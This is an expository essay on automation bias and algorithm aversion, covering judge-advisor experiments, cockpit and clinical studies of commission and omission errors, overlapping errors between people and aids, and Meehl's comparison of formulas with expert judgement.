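# Automation bias and peer influence: how well people use machine recommendations, other people's judgements and algorithmic risk scores

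## Machine advice, peer information and what it means to use them well

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits but now applies to anyone who makes decisions while seeing a computer's recommendation, such as a doctor reading a scan, a judge shown a defendant's risk score for rearrest, or a caseworker choosing which families to visit. Other people's judgements have a similar effect, which psychologists study as social influence. In both cases, a person who already has an opinion learns of another and must decide how far to adjust their own.

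Breast screening in Britain's National Health Service is a simple example of the problem. Two trained readers look at every mammogram, and if they disagree about calling the woman back for further tests, colleagues arbitrate. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. They used old images from 45,602 women whose later health they knew, so no patient's care depended on the result. If the first reader saw nothing wrong but the AI marked a suspicious area, two more clinicians had to arbitrate, using the images and the conflicting opinions of a colleague and a machine.

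Over the whole study, such pairs overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged for recall. They also overruled it on 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round.

The clinicians dismissed 93 cancers, but 96 percent of those 2,400 overrulings were right, and for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known position, the AI had not marked the right spot. Because a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, the high share of right overrulings is only weak evidence that the clinicians used the AI well. Judging that requires comparing their decisions with what someone would have done if they knew how good the AI and the readers were and where both tended to go wrong. The question is how close people come to that standard when they use advice from machines and from each other.

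### The terms

The AI in the screening study is a decision aid, a system that gives a person a recommendation, score or alert while the person makes the decision. The arbitrators could set its output aside, so the set-up also counts as human oversight, an arrangement in which a person can check, correct or overrule a system's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This wording does not cover relying on the output too little.

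Automation bias can lead to a commission error, in which someone follows a system's wrong recommendation, such as recalling a healthy woman because the software marked a shadow on her scan. It can also lead to an omission error, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a tumour in an unmarked scan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors in aviation and monitoring tasks. It defines automation bias as a tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". Judging whether someone relied "overly" on a system requires knowing how much reliance would have been right.

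Peer information is what a person learns about the judgements or choices of others who face the same question. The first reader's verdict on the mammogram is peer information for the arbitrators, and so is the average guess of a crowd. People do not always distinguish machines from peers. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians who look for melanoma likened AI to a colleague they ask for a second opinion. They differed on whether this colleague knew more than they did, about as much, or less, and how far to follow its advice depends heavily on which is true.

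### The standard experiment

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the judge-advisor system, in which a participant answers a question, receives advice and answers again. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked 1,500 people online to estimate how many people were in a photograph. After their first estimate, participants saw another number, labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, and then gave a final estimate. Only the label differed between the two kinds of advice, so any difference in how far participants moved their estimates had to come from it.

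The usual measure of that movement is the weight on advice, which Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997. It is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person covers:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Someone who first guesses 200, reads the advice 300 and settles on 230 has moved 30 out of a possible 100, which gives a weight of 0.3. Zero means that the person ignored the advice, 1 that they adopted it outright, and a negative value that they moved away from it. (Some researchers put absolute values above and below the line. A retreat from 200 to 170 then also comes out as 0.3.)

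Whether a weight of 0.3 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person taking the advice. If the person's estimate and the advice are both unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight with the smallest expected squared error is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two error variances. The best weight is then 0.5 for an equally accurate adviser, 0.8 for one whose typical error is half the person's, and about 0.3 for one whose typical error is one and a half times the person's. In their first two experiments, Bogert and colleagues always gave the true count as advice, so in hindsight every participant should have adopted it fully. The participants had no way of knowing this and could reasonably move only part of the way.

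Campagner and colleagues note that the measure is informative only for numerical answers, and it cannot show whether a change improved the answer. For yes/no questions, researchers therefore count the outcomes of cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. If the advice is right, the person either accepts the correction or rejects it. If the advice is wrong, the person either keeps the right answer or switches to the wrong one. Switching to the wrong answer is a commission error in the strictest sense. Its frequency is an established measure of automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software for pathologists.

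This design cannot measure omission errors when every question comes with advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares American military cadets with the general public, acknowledges that its own data have this limitation, because respondents never had the chance to correct an answer without first seeing advice.

### What a well-informed agent would do

A well-informed agent, in the sense used here, knows how reliable a source is (for a risk score, how well it ranks and predicts), how reliable they are themselves on the same sort of case, and how far the two sets of errors overlap. They then weight the source accordingly. Overlap is the least familiar of the three, and its effect needs an example to explain.

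A person answers a yes/no question correctly 80 percent of the time, and an aid does so 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, only the aid is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 percent of cases, and only the person is right in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent. They therefore disagree in 26 percent of cases, and the aid is right in 0.18 / 0.26 = 69 percent of those. They agree in the other 74 percent of cases. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of all cases, which is 0.72 / 0.74 = 97 percent of the cases where they agree.

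Now suppose the person makes every error that the aid makes, as could happen if both miss the same faint tumours. The aid is then right whenever the two disagree. Their agreement is less reliable than before, however, because they are right in only 80 of the 90 cases in which they agree, or 89 percent. The table also shows the opposite extreme, in which the two never err on the same case.

| Per 100 cases | No shared errors | Independent errors | Person shares every error of the aid |
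|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the aid right | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Aid right when they disagree | 67% | 69% | 100% |
| Right when they agree | 100% | 97% | 89% |

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) expresses overlap as the covariance of human and AI errors, which is the share of cases where both are wrong minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In the table, the covariance rises from −0.02 on the left through 0 to 0.08 on the right.

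Someone who doesn't know that their errors overlap with an adviser's is most likely to go wrong when they and the adviser agree. If they treat the errors as independent, they will be 97 percent sure after a confirmation that warrants only 89 percent, so they expect one error in 37 such cases and get one in nine. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes it in a formal model of a person with an AI assistant. In the model, beyond a certain overlap, the harm from misusing shared information outweighs the benefit of the AI's own information, and the assisted person no longer beats the better of the two working alone. The same problem arises with colleagues, since two radiologists from one department may have learned to overlook the same things.

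Overlap also limits how much even the best possible user could gain. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the error structure a person and a model need to do better together than either does alone. On a range of forecasting tests, current models did not naturally have this structure, and prompts meant to make their errors differ more from human errors helped little.

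### Why following wrong advice does not prove bias

In every column of the table, the cases where only the aid is right outnumber the cases where only the person is right by ten per hundred. This difference equals the gap between their accuracies, however much their errors overlap. A person with no other information about the case should therefore side with this aid in every disagreement, and will then be right 90 percent of the time instead of 80.

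Such a person will also follow all of the aid's wrong advice. If their errors are independent of the aid's, they lose eight right answers per hundred cases and gain eighteen. They get the worst possible score on the usual measure of automation bias because they make a commission error at every opportunity. Yet no other policy open to them would get more answers right, so commission errors alone do not prove bias.

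The same caution applies to omission errors. If an alarm catches nine faults in ten, in a factory where one item in a hundred is faulty, then roughly one in a thousand of the items it doesn't flag will be faulty. Whether an inspector should check all of those items by hand depends on how serious a missed fault would be and what else the inspector could do with the time.

In one medical experiment, an AI's advice corrected far more errors than it introduced. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI's diagnosis and decided again. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and it was right in 379. Across the 499 disagreements, only 13 right first diagnoses became wrong final ones. When clinicians rejected the AI's answer, they ended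 up right in only 33 of 104 cases. Accepting it would not necessarily have corrected all of the other 71, because an ear can have any of several diseases, so the clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong.

A further clue about the case can justify an override if the person can see it and the aid's record does not reflect it. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after the example of a man whose habits predict an evening at the cinema but who broke his leg this morning. In the example with independent errors, the aid is right in 18 disagreements for every 8 in which the person is right. Acting on a clue therefore improves accuracy only if the clue is more than 18/8 = 2.25 times as common in disagreements where the aid is wrong as in those where it is right. If a clue appears in six of the eight disagreements in which the aid is wrong and three of the eighteen in which it is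 right, overriding the aid in those nine cases corrects six errors and introduces three, which raises accuracy from 90 to 93 percent. If the person shares every error of the aid, no clue can help, because the aid is never wrong when the two disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) formally proves the general result that a person and an AI together outperform both members of the pair only when disagreements are resolved in favour of whoever is right.

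Accuracy depends on which advice people reject as well as how much. Suppose a second person also overrides the aid in nine of the 26 disagreements but picks the nine at random. This person follows the aid as often as the person with the clue but is right only 86.5 percent of the time, which is worse than someone who never overrides it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this distinction into a method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Researchers commonly define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Guo and colleagues object that this definition mixes up people's beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy with their ability to judge a single case. It also counts a wrong choice in a close case as heavily as an obvious mistake. Under a fairer definition, used from here on, people rely on advice appropriately if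 they follow it when it is more likely to be right than their own judgement, and not otherwise.

Their own measure of reliance is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person's performance with two benchmarks. The lower is the better result from always following the AI or always following the human, and the upper is what a perfectly rational user of the same information would achieve. In the worked example these are 90 and 93 percent. They divide the gap between the person's performance and the upper benchmark into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and a loss from following it in the wrong cases. Campagner and colleagues object that the probability of following the AI doesn't show whether people reject it when it is wrong. That is true of the probability alone, but the second kind of loss captures much of this missing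 information.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments and found results that the original analyses had not brought out. In one experiment, participants answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They relied on it more than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its answers. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal user could hardly have improved on it, so an experiment like that gives people almost no chance to show good judgement in overriding the AI.

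Researchers and practitioners disagree about where people fall on this scale. Some think people defer too much to machines, stop looking for evidence too soon and so adopt errors they could have caught. Others think people defer too little, keeping to their own judgement when a better one is available and judging algorithms harshly for mistakes they would forgive in a human. A third group thinks people rely on advice about as much as is reasonable, given what they can know of its quality and their own, and that many of their apparent errors are the expected result of following a source that is usually right.

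## The view that people defer too much to machines

The claim that people defer too much to machines comes mainly from human factors research, which studies how people work with technical systems. The psychologists who developed it accepted that automation usually makes flying safer, but they worried that pilots who stopped watching the instruments would miss the minority of cases in which it fails. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance the "misuse" of automation and contrasted it with "disuse", in which people neglect a system that outperforms them. Disuse received far less attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that, among the studies it found that blame automation bias on excessive trust, only Parasuraman and Riley's mentions the opposite fault.

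### The flight experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the clearest test of this view in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also watched a map and gauges, and had to press a particular button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

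There were 100 such events over the eight flights. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, gave no prompt for six and recommended the wrong action for six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
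| Events missed, of the six without a prompt | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.9 | n/a |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong directives. Only one student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed them all.

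The gauges and the map gave these students better evidence than the aid's advice did. A well-informed agent who checked them would not have followed any of the wrong directives.

The aid still raised the overall score. Its users got eleven more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the twelve events where it failed. But a student who obeyed every directive and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, and the average student with the aid got 88.7. A student who checked every directive and scanned the gauges in between could have come close to 100. By the two benchmarks of Guo and colleagues, these students added almost nothing to what the machine could do alone.

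The students with the aid tracked the target no better than the other students and found the work no easier. This suggests that lack of time was not the reason they failed to check the gauges. Each look at a gauge took their eyes off the joystick task, so skipping those looks should have freed some attention for tracking. However, the unaided students did worse than the figure of 3 percent suggests. For the unannounced events, the experimenters counted any button press as noticing, even a wrong one. On the 88 ordinary events, where the press had to be right, the same students failed 18 percent of the time.

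On average, the students underrated the aid. They thought it announced 81 percent of events and that 82 percent of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. Those who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This is only suggestive, because the analysis covered just 39 students and they may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves in hindsight.

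Results from students at a desktop computer are a poor guide to how trained pilots behave. A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens, in *Automation Bias* (1998). According to the trade publication Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. When the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them during preparation of five other indicators they could consult.

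In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Shutting down the engine was therefore the riskier choice by their own standard. This weakens the defence that they were being cautious, since ignoring a real fire might be worse than losing a healthy engine.

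Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had decided, they tended to "remember" cues that had been absent. A pilot who recalls other signs of a fire will probably also believe that he checked for them. Asking people afterwards whether they verified a recommendation is therefore a poor way to find out if they did.

The false alarm alone cannot show how many of the pilots would have believed an equally false report from a less automated source. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 experiment that gives more direct evidence. Mosier and others gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. With an automated checklist, 75 percent of pilots did so, three times the 25 percent who did with a traditional one.

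Effects of this size are unusual. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research on automation bias in 2012, much of it on software that advises clinicians, and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. At that rate, someone who makes 20 errors in 100 cases without advice would make about 25 if the advice were wrong every time. The estimate covers only cases in which the software is wrong, so it doesn't establish whether people would be better off without the software.

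### How a recommendation displaces other evidence

Mosier and colleagues traced automation bias to people using automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Checking a good aid takes effort and almost always confirms what the aid indicated, so people gradually stop doing it. Skitka told Aviation Today that "people like to take short cuts" and compared the effect to social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. In this comparison, the computer is the team member people rely on to do the checking.

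She also thought that people may obey a computer as they would an authority. These explanations lead to different predictions. A person who is only saving effort should drop a wrong recommendation on seeing the contrary evidence, while one who regards the computer as an authority might not. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that a belief that computers make better decisions strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation when all the information was in plain view. When people had to look for the information, that belief mattered much less than vigilance and effort.

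In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule to find out what information people check. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause and the participant had to get it repaired while doing two other tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. Participants could verify most diagnoses from two to four readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer could log which readings the participant opened before accepting the diagnosis.

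In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Among participants who had opened everything, only a minority made the error. Manzey and colleagues concluded that most of these commission errors came from a withdrawal of attention, with participants failing to collect all the evidence rather than weighing it badly. Participants who had not seen the aid fail during training were more likely to skip the checks.

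The remaining people opened the right readings and accepted the wrong diagnosis anyway. Some may have noticed the contradiction and decided that the aid was more likely to be right than they were, which Manzey and colleagues call active discounting. Others may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, as a driver can look straight at a motorcycle and pull out in front of it. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

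Knowingly discounting a reading and failing to take it in are hard to tell apart, since both leave the same clicks in the log. Jovchevski and colleagues note that evidence on the question was scarce when Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed it in 2010. The difference affects what counts as bias. Someone who knowingly discounts a reading might have good reason to, if the aid is usually right and readings are sometimes misleading, whereas someone who fails to take it in has made no such judgement. A rule that forces people to open every reading would help those who skip the evidence, but it could do little for those who already open the readings without taking them in.

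### Complacency and the attentional model

Research on complacency developed separately from research on automation bias, which concerns how people use automated advice. Complacency means watching an automated process too little when supervising it. Researchers measure it by comparing how many malfunctions supervisors miss with how many are missed by people who control the process by hand. In Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same shift of attention.

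Whether people defer too much depends first on the system, the task and the person. Systems differ in whether they recommend an action or only supply an analysis, and in whether they display their confidence in each case. Tasks differ in workload, time pressure and who is accountable for the result. Under unfavourable conditions, a person comes to trust the system more than it deserves, consciously or not, and shifts attention away from the underlying data. The person then misses a malfunction in a process they are supervising, or accepts a wrong recommendation without checking it.

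The system is usually right, so most of these occasions pass without harm, and each one that does gives the person another reason not to check. Manzey and colleagues studied this development over time in their second experiment and found that failures of the aid affected people more strongly than reliable performance did. This is partly reassuring, since it shows that people adjust. But users of a better system see fewer failures, and they may work with a very good one for months before its first serious mistake.

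The evidence for other parts of the model is mixed. Under the model, an aid that recommends an action should cause more bias than one that only describes the situation. Sarter and Schroeder found this in 2001 with pilots who had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. One display showed where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both displays improved the pilots' decisions when the information was accurate and worsened them when it was not, but the display that recommended a response did more harm. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, however, automation bias appeared whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair after the participant confirmed it.

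Competing tasks also matter less than early researchers assumed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people doing only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace with a computer's help. Divided attention may make the bias worse, but it cannot be the only cause.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge had argued much earlier that the problem lies in the job that automation leaves to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial control rooms, she described how automating a process can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions. The more advanced the system, the more may depend on those rare interventions. The operator therefore needs more skill than someone who runs the process by hand all day, but gets less practice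 and so loses skill. In an emergency, the operator also needs time to work out what state the process is in.

Between emergencies the operator has to watch for the next one, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth from 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information where very little happened for more than about half an hour. She concluded that automatic alarms have to do the watching. This only moves the difficulty, because someone must then notice when an alarm fails to sound. The students in the flight experiment faced that very task and missed 41 percent of the unannounced events. (In a follow-up study, adding a second person to watch the same screen did not help.)

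A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working well. A decision aid that is more accurate than its user creates the same difficulty. If the user's judgement were good enough to catch most of the aid's mistakes, there would be less need for the aid.

*Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, applies her argument to drivers who are supposed to take over a self-driving car in an emergency. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends it to criticise the whole discipline of human factors for treating the variability of human performance as a liability to be controlled, even though the discipline's own procedures and automation would hardly work without people who adapt. If Bainbridge is right, more diligent and sceptical operators would make the same omission errors, and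 the remedy is to change what operators are asked to do.

### Whether following the machine is a moral failing

Relying too much on machines can be fatal. In 2003, during the war in Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, links automation bias to harms that range "from false legal accusations to death".

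Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes work a person who defers to the machine can be morally at fault. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, which they regard as negligence. In strong automation bias, the operator has seen the contrary evidence, and may have reached the right answer, but follows the system anyway. They call this epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of whose judgement it is.

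It is fair to call someone negligent for skipping an easy check before a dangerous step, as the pilots did when they shut down the engine. It is harder to say the same of Bainbridge's operator. Jovchevski and colleagues excuse people whose workload makes checking unreasonable, but otherwise they count evidence as accessible if a trained person could recognise it "with optimal cognitive effort". Mackworth's participants could not keep up that kind of effort for an hour.

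Strong automation bias is the more original part of their theory, but an anonymous reviewer doubted that it exists, because people who give up a right answer for the system's wrong one may have been unsure of their own, and deferring could then be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when the system's performance doesn't warrant it, however confident the user is, and that this can be judged from the outcomes. They cite an experiment in which pathologists changed their estimate to match an AI's in 67 of 560 cases, 38 times for the worse and 29 times for the better, and they count the 38 as bias. But the pathologists could not know beforehand which changes would turn out badly, and the difference between 38 and 29 could be due to chance.

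Their other evidence comes from a game that Klingbeil and others ran in 2024. Participants studied another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 percent of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44 percent of those told that an AI recommended it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The participants clearly set aside their own judgement because of the AI label. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on how well they could reasonably expect an AI to predict other players.

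Jovchevski and colleagues invented a better example of bias. A loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's data contain too few people who live on short-term gigs, but still follows its rating because the AI has usually been right. This is a mistake even by the standard of a well-informed agent, because the officer has ignored a clue that the AI is less reliable for this applicant than for most. An officer without that clue might have done well to defer.

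Jovchevski and colleagues give two reasons why strong automation bias is wrong apart from the errors it causes. One is that it undermines the operator's autonomy. They imagine a radiologist who sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient smoked heavily. The radiologist judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software has classified it as benign. Acting against one's own judgement looks inconsistent, and on many philosophical accounts a person cannot act autonomously on beliefs that plainly conflict.

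They concede that the argument fails if the radiologist is unsure and sincerely believes that the software is better at such cases, since those beliefs are consistent. They therefore add that autonomy requires the ability to revise one's beliefs, and that someone who keeps deferring after repeated errors may have lost it. Manzey and colleagues found that people react strongly to an aid's failures, so few real users may keep deferring in this way. A simpler objection to discharging the patient is that it is a bad decision about risk, whatever its effect on the radiologist's autonomy. Even if the software were right in nine out of ten such disagreements, a one in ten chance of missing a cancer would justify a follow-up scan.

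Another version of the autonomy argument concerns institutions. If staff must justify in writing every departure from a recommendation, and lose their skills through lack of practice, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. This complaint is serious, but it is mostly about the employer. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves say that deference under institutional pressure is not automation bias, and give the example of doctors who follow a prescription-monitoring system because they fear being flagged as overprescribers.

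Their other reason is a duty to the people the decision affects. They start from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many philosophers hold that only a being who understands the value of a life should decide to end it. A human who approves every target just because the machine recommends it meets that demand only formally. In their view, the decision-maker owes the affected person reasons specific to the case, and "the system has usually been right" is not enough. They even consider a death caused through such deference morally more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous weapon.

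The argument is strongest for decisions that are partly moral, such as whether an attack is worth the expected civilian deaths, because a record of accurate classification does not settle them. It is weaker for questions of fact. A patient with a nodule mainly wants the doctor to find out whether it is cancer, and a reliable test's record is evidence about that. Doctors act every day on laboratory results they cannot repeat themselves, and nobody thinks this wrongs their patients. Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference to systems that clearly outperform people on tasks that people cannot verify. They can therefore condemn deference on a factual question only if the person had good reason to think the system was wrong in that case. Showing this takes the same evidence about reliability and overlapping errors as showing that the deference was a mistake.

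## The view that people defer too little

Whether someone was wrong to defer depends on how reliable the source was, so the view that people defer too little begins with evidence about reliability. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways of making predictions from facts about a person: clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts and makes a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as an equation, a table or a simple tally combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the rule was at least as accurate as the experts.

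Robyn Dawes, William Grove and Daniel Kahneman later took up the argument that if a formula usually matches or beats an expert, most departures from it will leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. On this view, the typical mistake of a doctor or manager who has an accurate score is to disregard it.

### The record of formulas against experts

Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they know of, from 1928, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 parolees in Illinois to count how many of 21 facts about each man favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this tally, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

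In 1941 Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale predicted the correct one of five possible outcomes for about 81 percent of patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45 percent. Some of the items were clinical impressions, such as whether a patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. The scale's advantage therefore cannot have come from better measurements or sophisticated statistics.

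Grove later gathered every such study he could find on health or human behaviour. There were 136, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failure. Formulas did clearly better in 64, experts in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The full report of this meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent.

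In most of the studies, the experts had an advantage because they had all the information that went into the formula and more. The formula never had more information than the experts. Long experience and extra years of training made little difference to how well experts did against the formula. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute these results to chance and the experts' additional information.

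The 64 ties are harder to interpret. A difference counted as clear only if it was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent of predictions right, so either side can have a modest advantage in a tie. Grove and Meehl would award ties to the formula because it usually costs less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The lower cost is a good reason for a hospital to choose the formula, but it doesn't show that a doctor who departs from it will make more mistakes.

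### Why formulas win

Kuncel (2013) concludes from earlier reviews that people gather facts well but combine them less well. Grove and Meehl compare combining facts to working out the total for a shopping basket. A cashier adds up the prices rather than guessing the total by looking at the items, and a prediction from a dozen facts also requires a sum.

Extra information may not help someone who combines it badly. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had both figures, several other test scores, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

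Experts tend to give facts the wrong weights. They also apply their own weights inconsistently, so the same file can lead to different predictions on different days. Kahneman and two co-authors wrote a book about this inconsistency, which they called noise. Goldberg showed in 1970 how much inconsistency alone can matter. He used ratings from 29 clinicians, who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their personality test profiles. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the test scores, without using the true diagnoses. All 29 equations matched the true diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated.

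Each equation had roughly the same weights as its clinician but applied them the same way every time. Suppose a judgement consists of a fixed rule plus random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. Then

accuracy of the judgement = accuracy of the rule × √reliability

where accuracy is the correlation with the outcome, and reliability is the correlation between two judgements of the same case by the same person. If the rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and the reliability is 0.64, the judgement's correlation is 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40. A person who does nothing but apply the rule consistently recovers the missing 0.10.

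Fifteen studies have replicated Goldberg's result on various tasks, although the advantage is small. The result is also weaker evidence of clinicians' skill than it may appear, because Dawes and Corrigan found in 1974 that randomly chosen weights did as well as weights copied from experts. Their finding suggests that for many predictions, adding up the right facts consistently matters more than weighting them well.

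In an earlier study by Goldberg, judges practised on 861 trials with immediate feedback and still did worse than an equation that gave equal weight to four test scores.

### From accurate formulas to mistaken overrides

An expert may still know something that the formula leaves out, as in Meehl's own broken-leg example. Grove and Meehl reply that an expert and a formula are equally accurate where they agree. If experts were right more often than wrong when they disagreed with the formula, they would therefore be more accurate overall. The studies show that experts are rarely more accurate than formulas, so their departures from the formula must tend to be mistakes.

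This reasoning holds for the 64 studies in which formulas clearly outperformed experts. When the two are equally accurate, however, experts are right in about half of their disagreements with the formula, so departing from it does not reduce accuracy on average. Disagreements also count as departures in this argument even if the expert never saw the formula's prediction, whereas an expert who has seen it can choose when to disagree.

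Grove and Meehl acknowledge that some disagreements arise because the expert has noticed a special fact, but many others arise only because the expert weights the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Good overrides could therefore be hidden among careless ones. In an invented example, a formula gets 70 of 100 yes/no cases right, a clinician gets 60 right, and they disagree on 20.

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
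|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician noticed a special fact | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The clinician weighted ordinary facts differently | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| All disagreements | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 75% of disagreements with the formula. The clinician would get 72 cases right by following the formula except in the four special cases, which is more than the formula alone gets right. A manager who banned only those four overrides would lower the clinician's score from 60 to 58 and leave the careless disagreements in place.

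Grove and Meehl therefore recommend that experts follow the formula by default and set a high threshold for overriding it. They doubt that many real cases meet the threshold. A broken leg in a cast is easy to see, and everyone knows that it prevents a trip to the cinema. But when a parole board makes an exception for a man because he has a supportive new girlfriend, it can't be sure that she is supportive or that her support will make a difference. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had measured whether such exceptions improve predictions, so this part of their argument was an inference.

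### Losing confidence after an error

Many professionals ignored these findings. Grove and Meehl blamed poor scientific education above all, along with fear for jobs and damage to professional pride. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) offered a later explanation, that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of an algorithm or to those of a less accurate human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform the human.

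Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The pilots and students who trusted a faulty aid had often seen too few of its failures, whereas people here had seen the failures and drew too strong a conclusion from them. A well-informed agent would treat each forecast as evidence of the forecaster's error rate, and so would be more willing to choose an algorithm after seeing it outperform a person.

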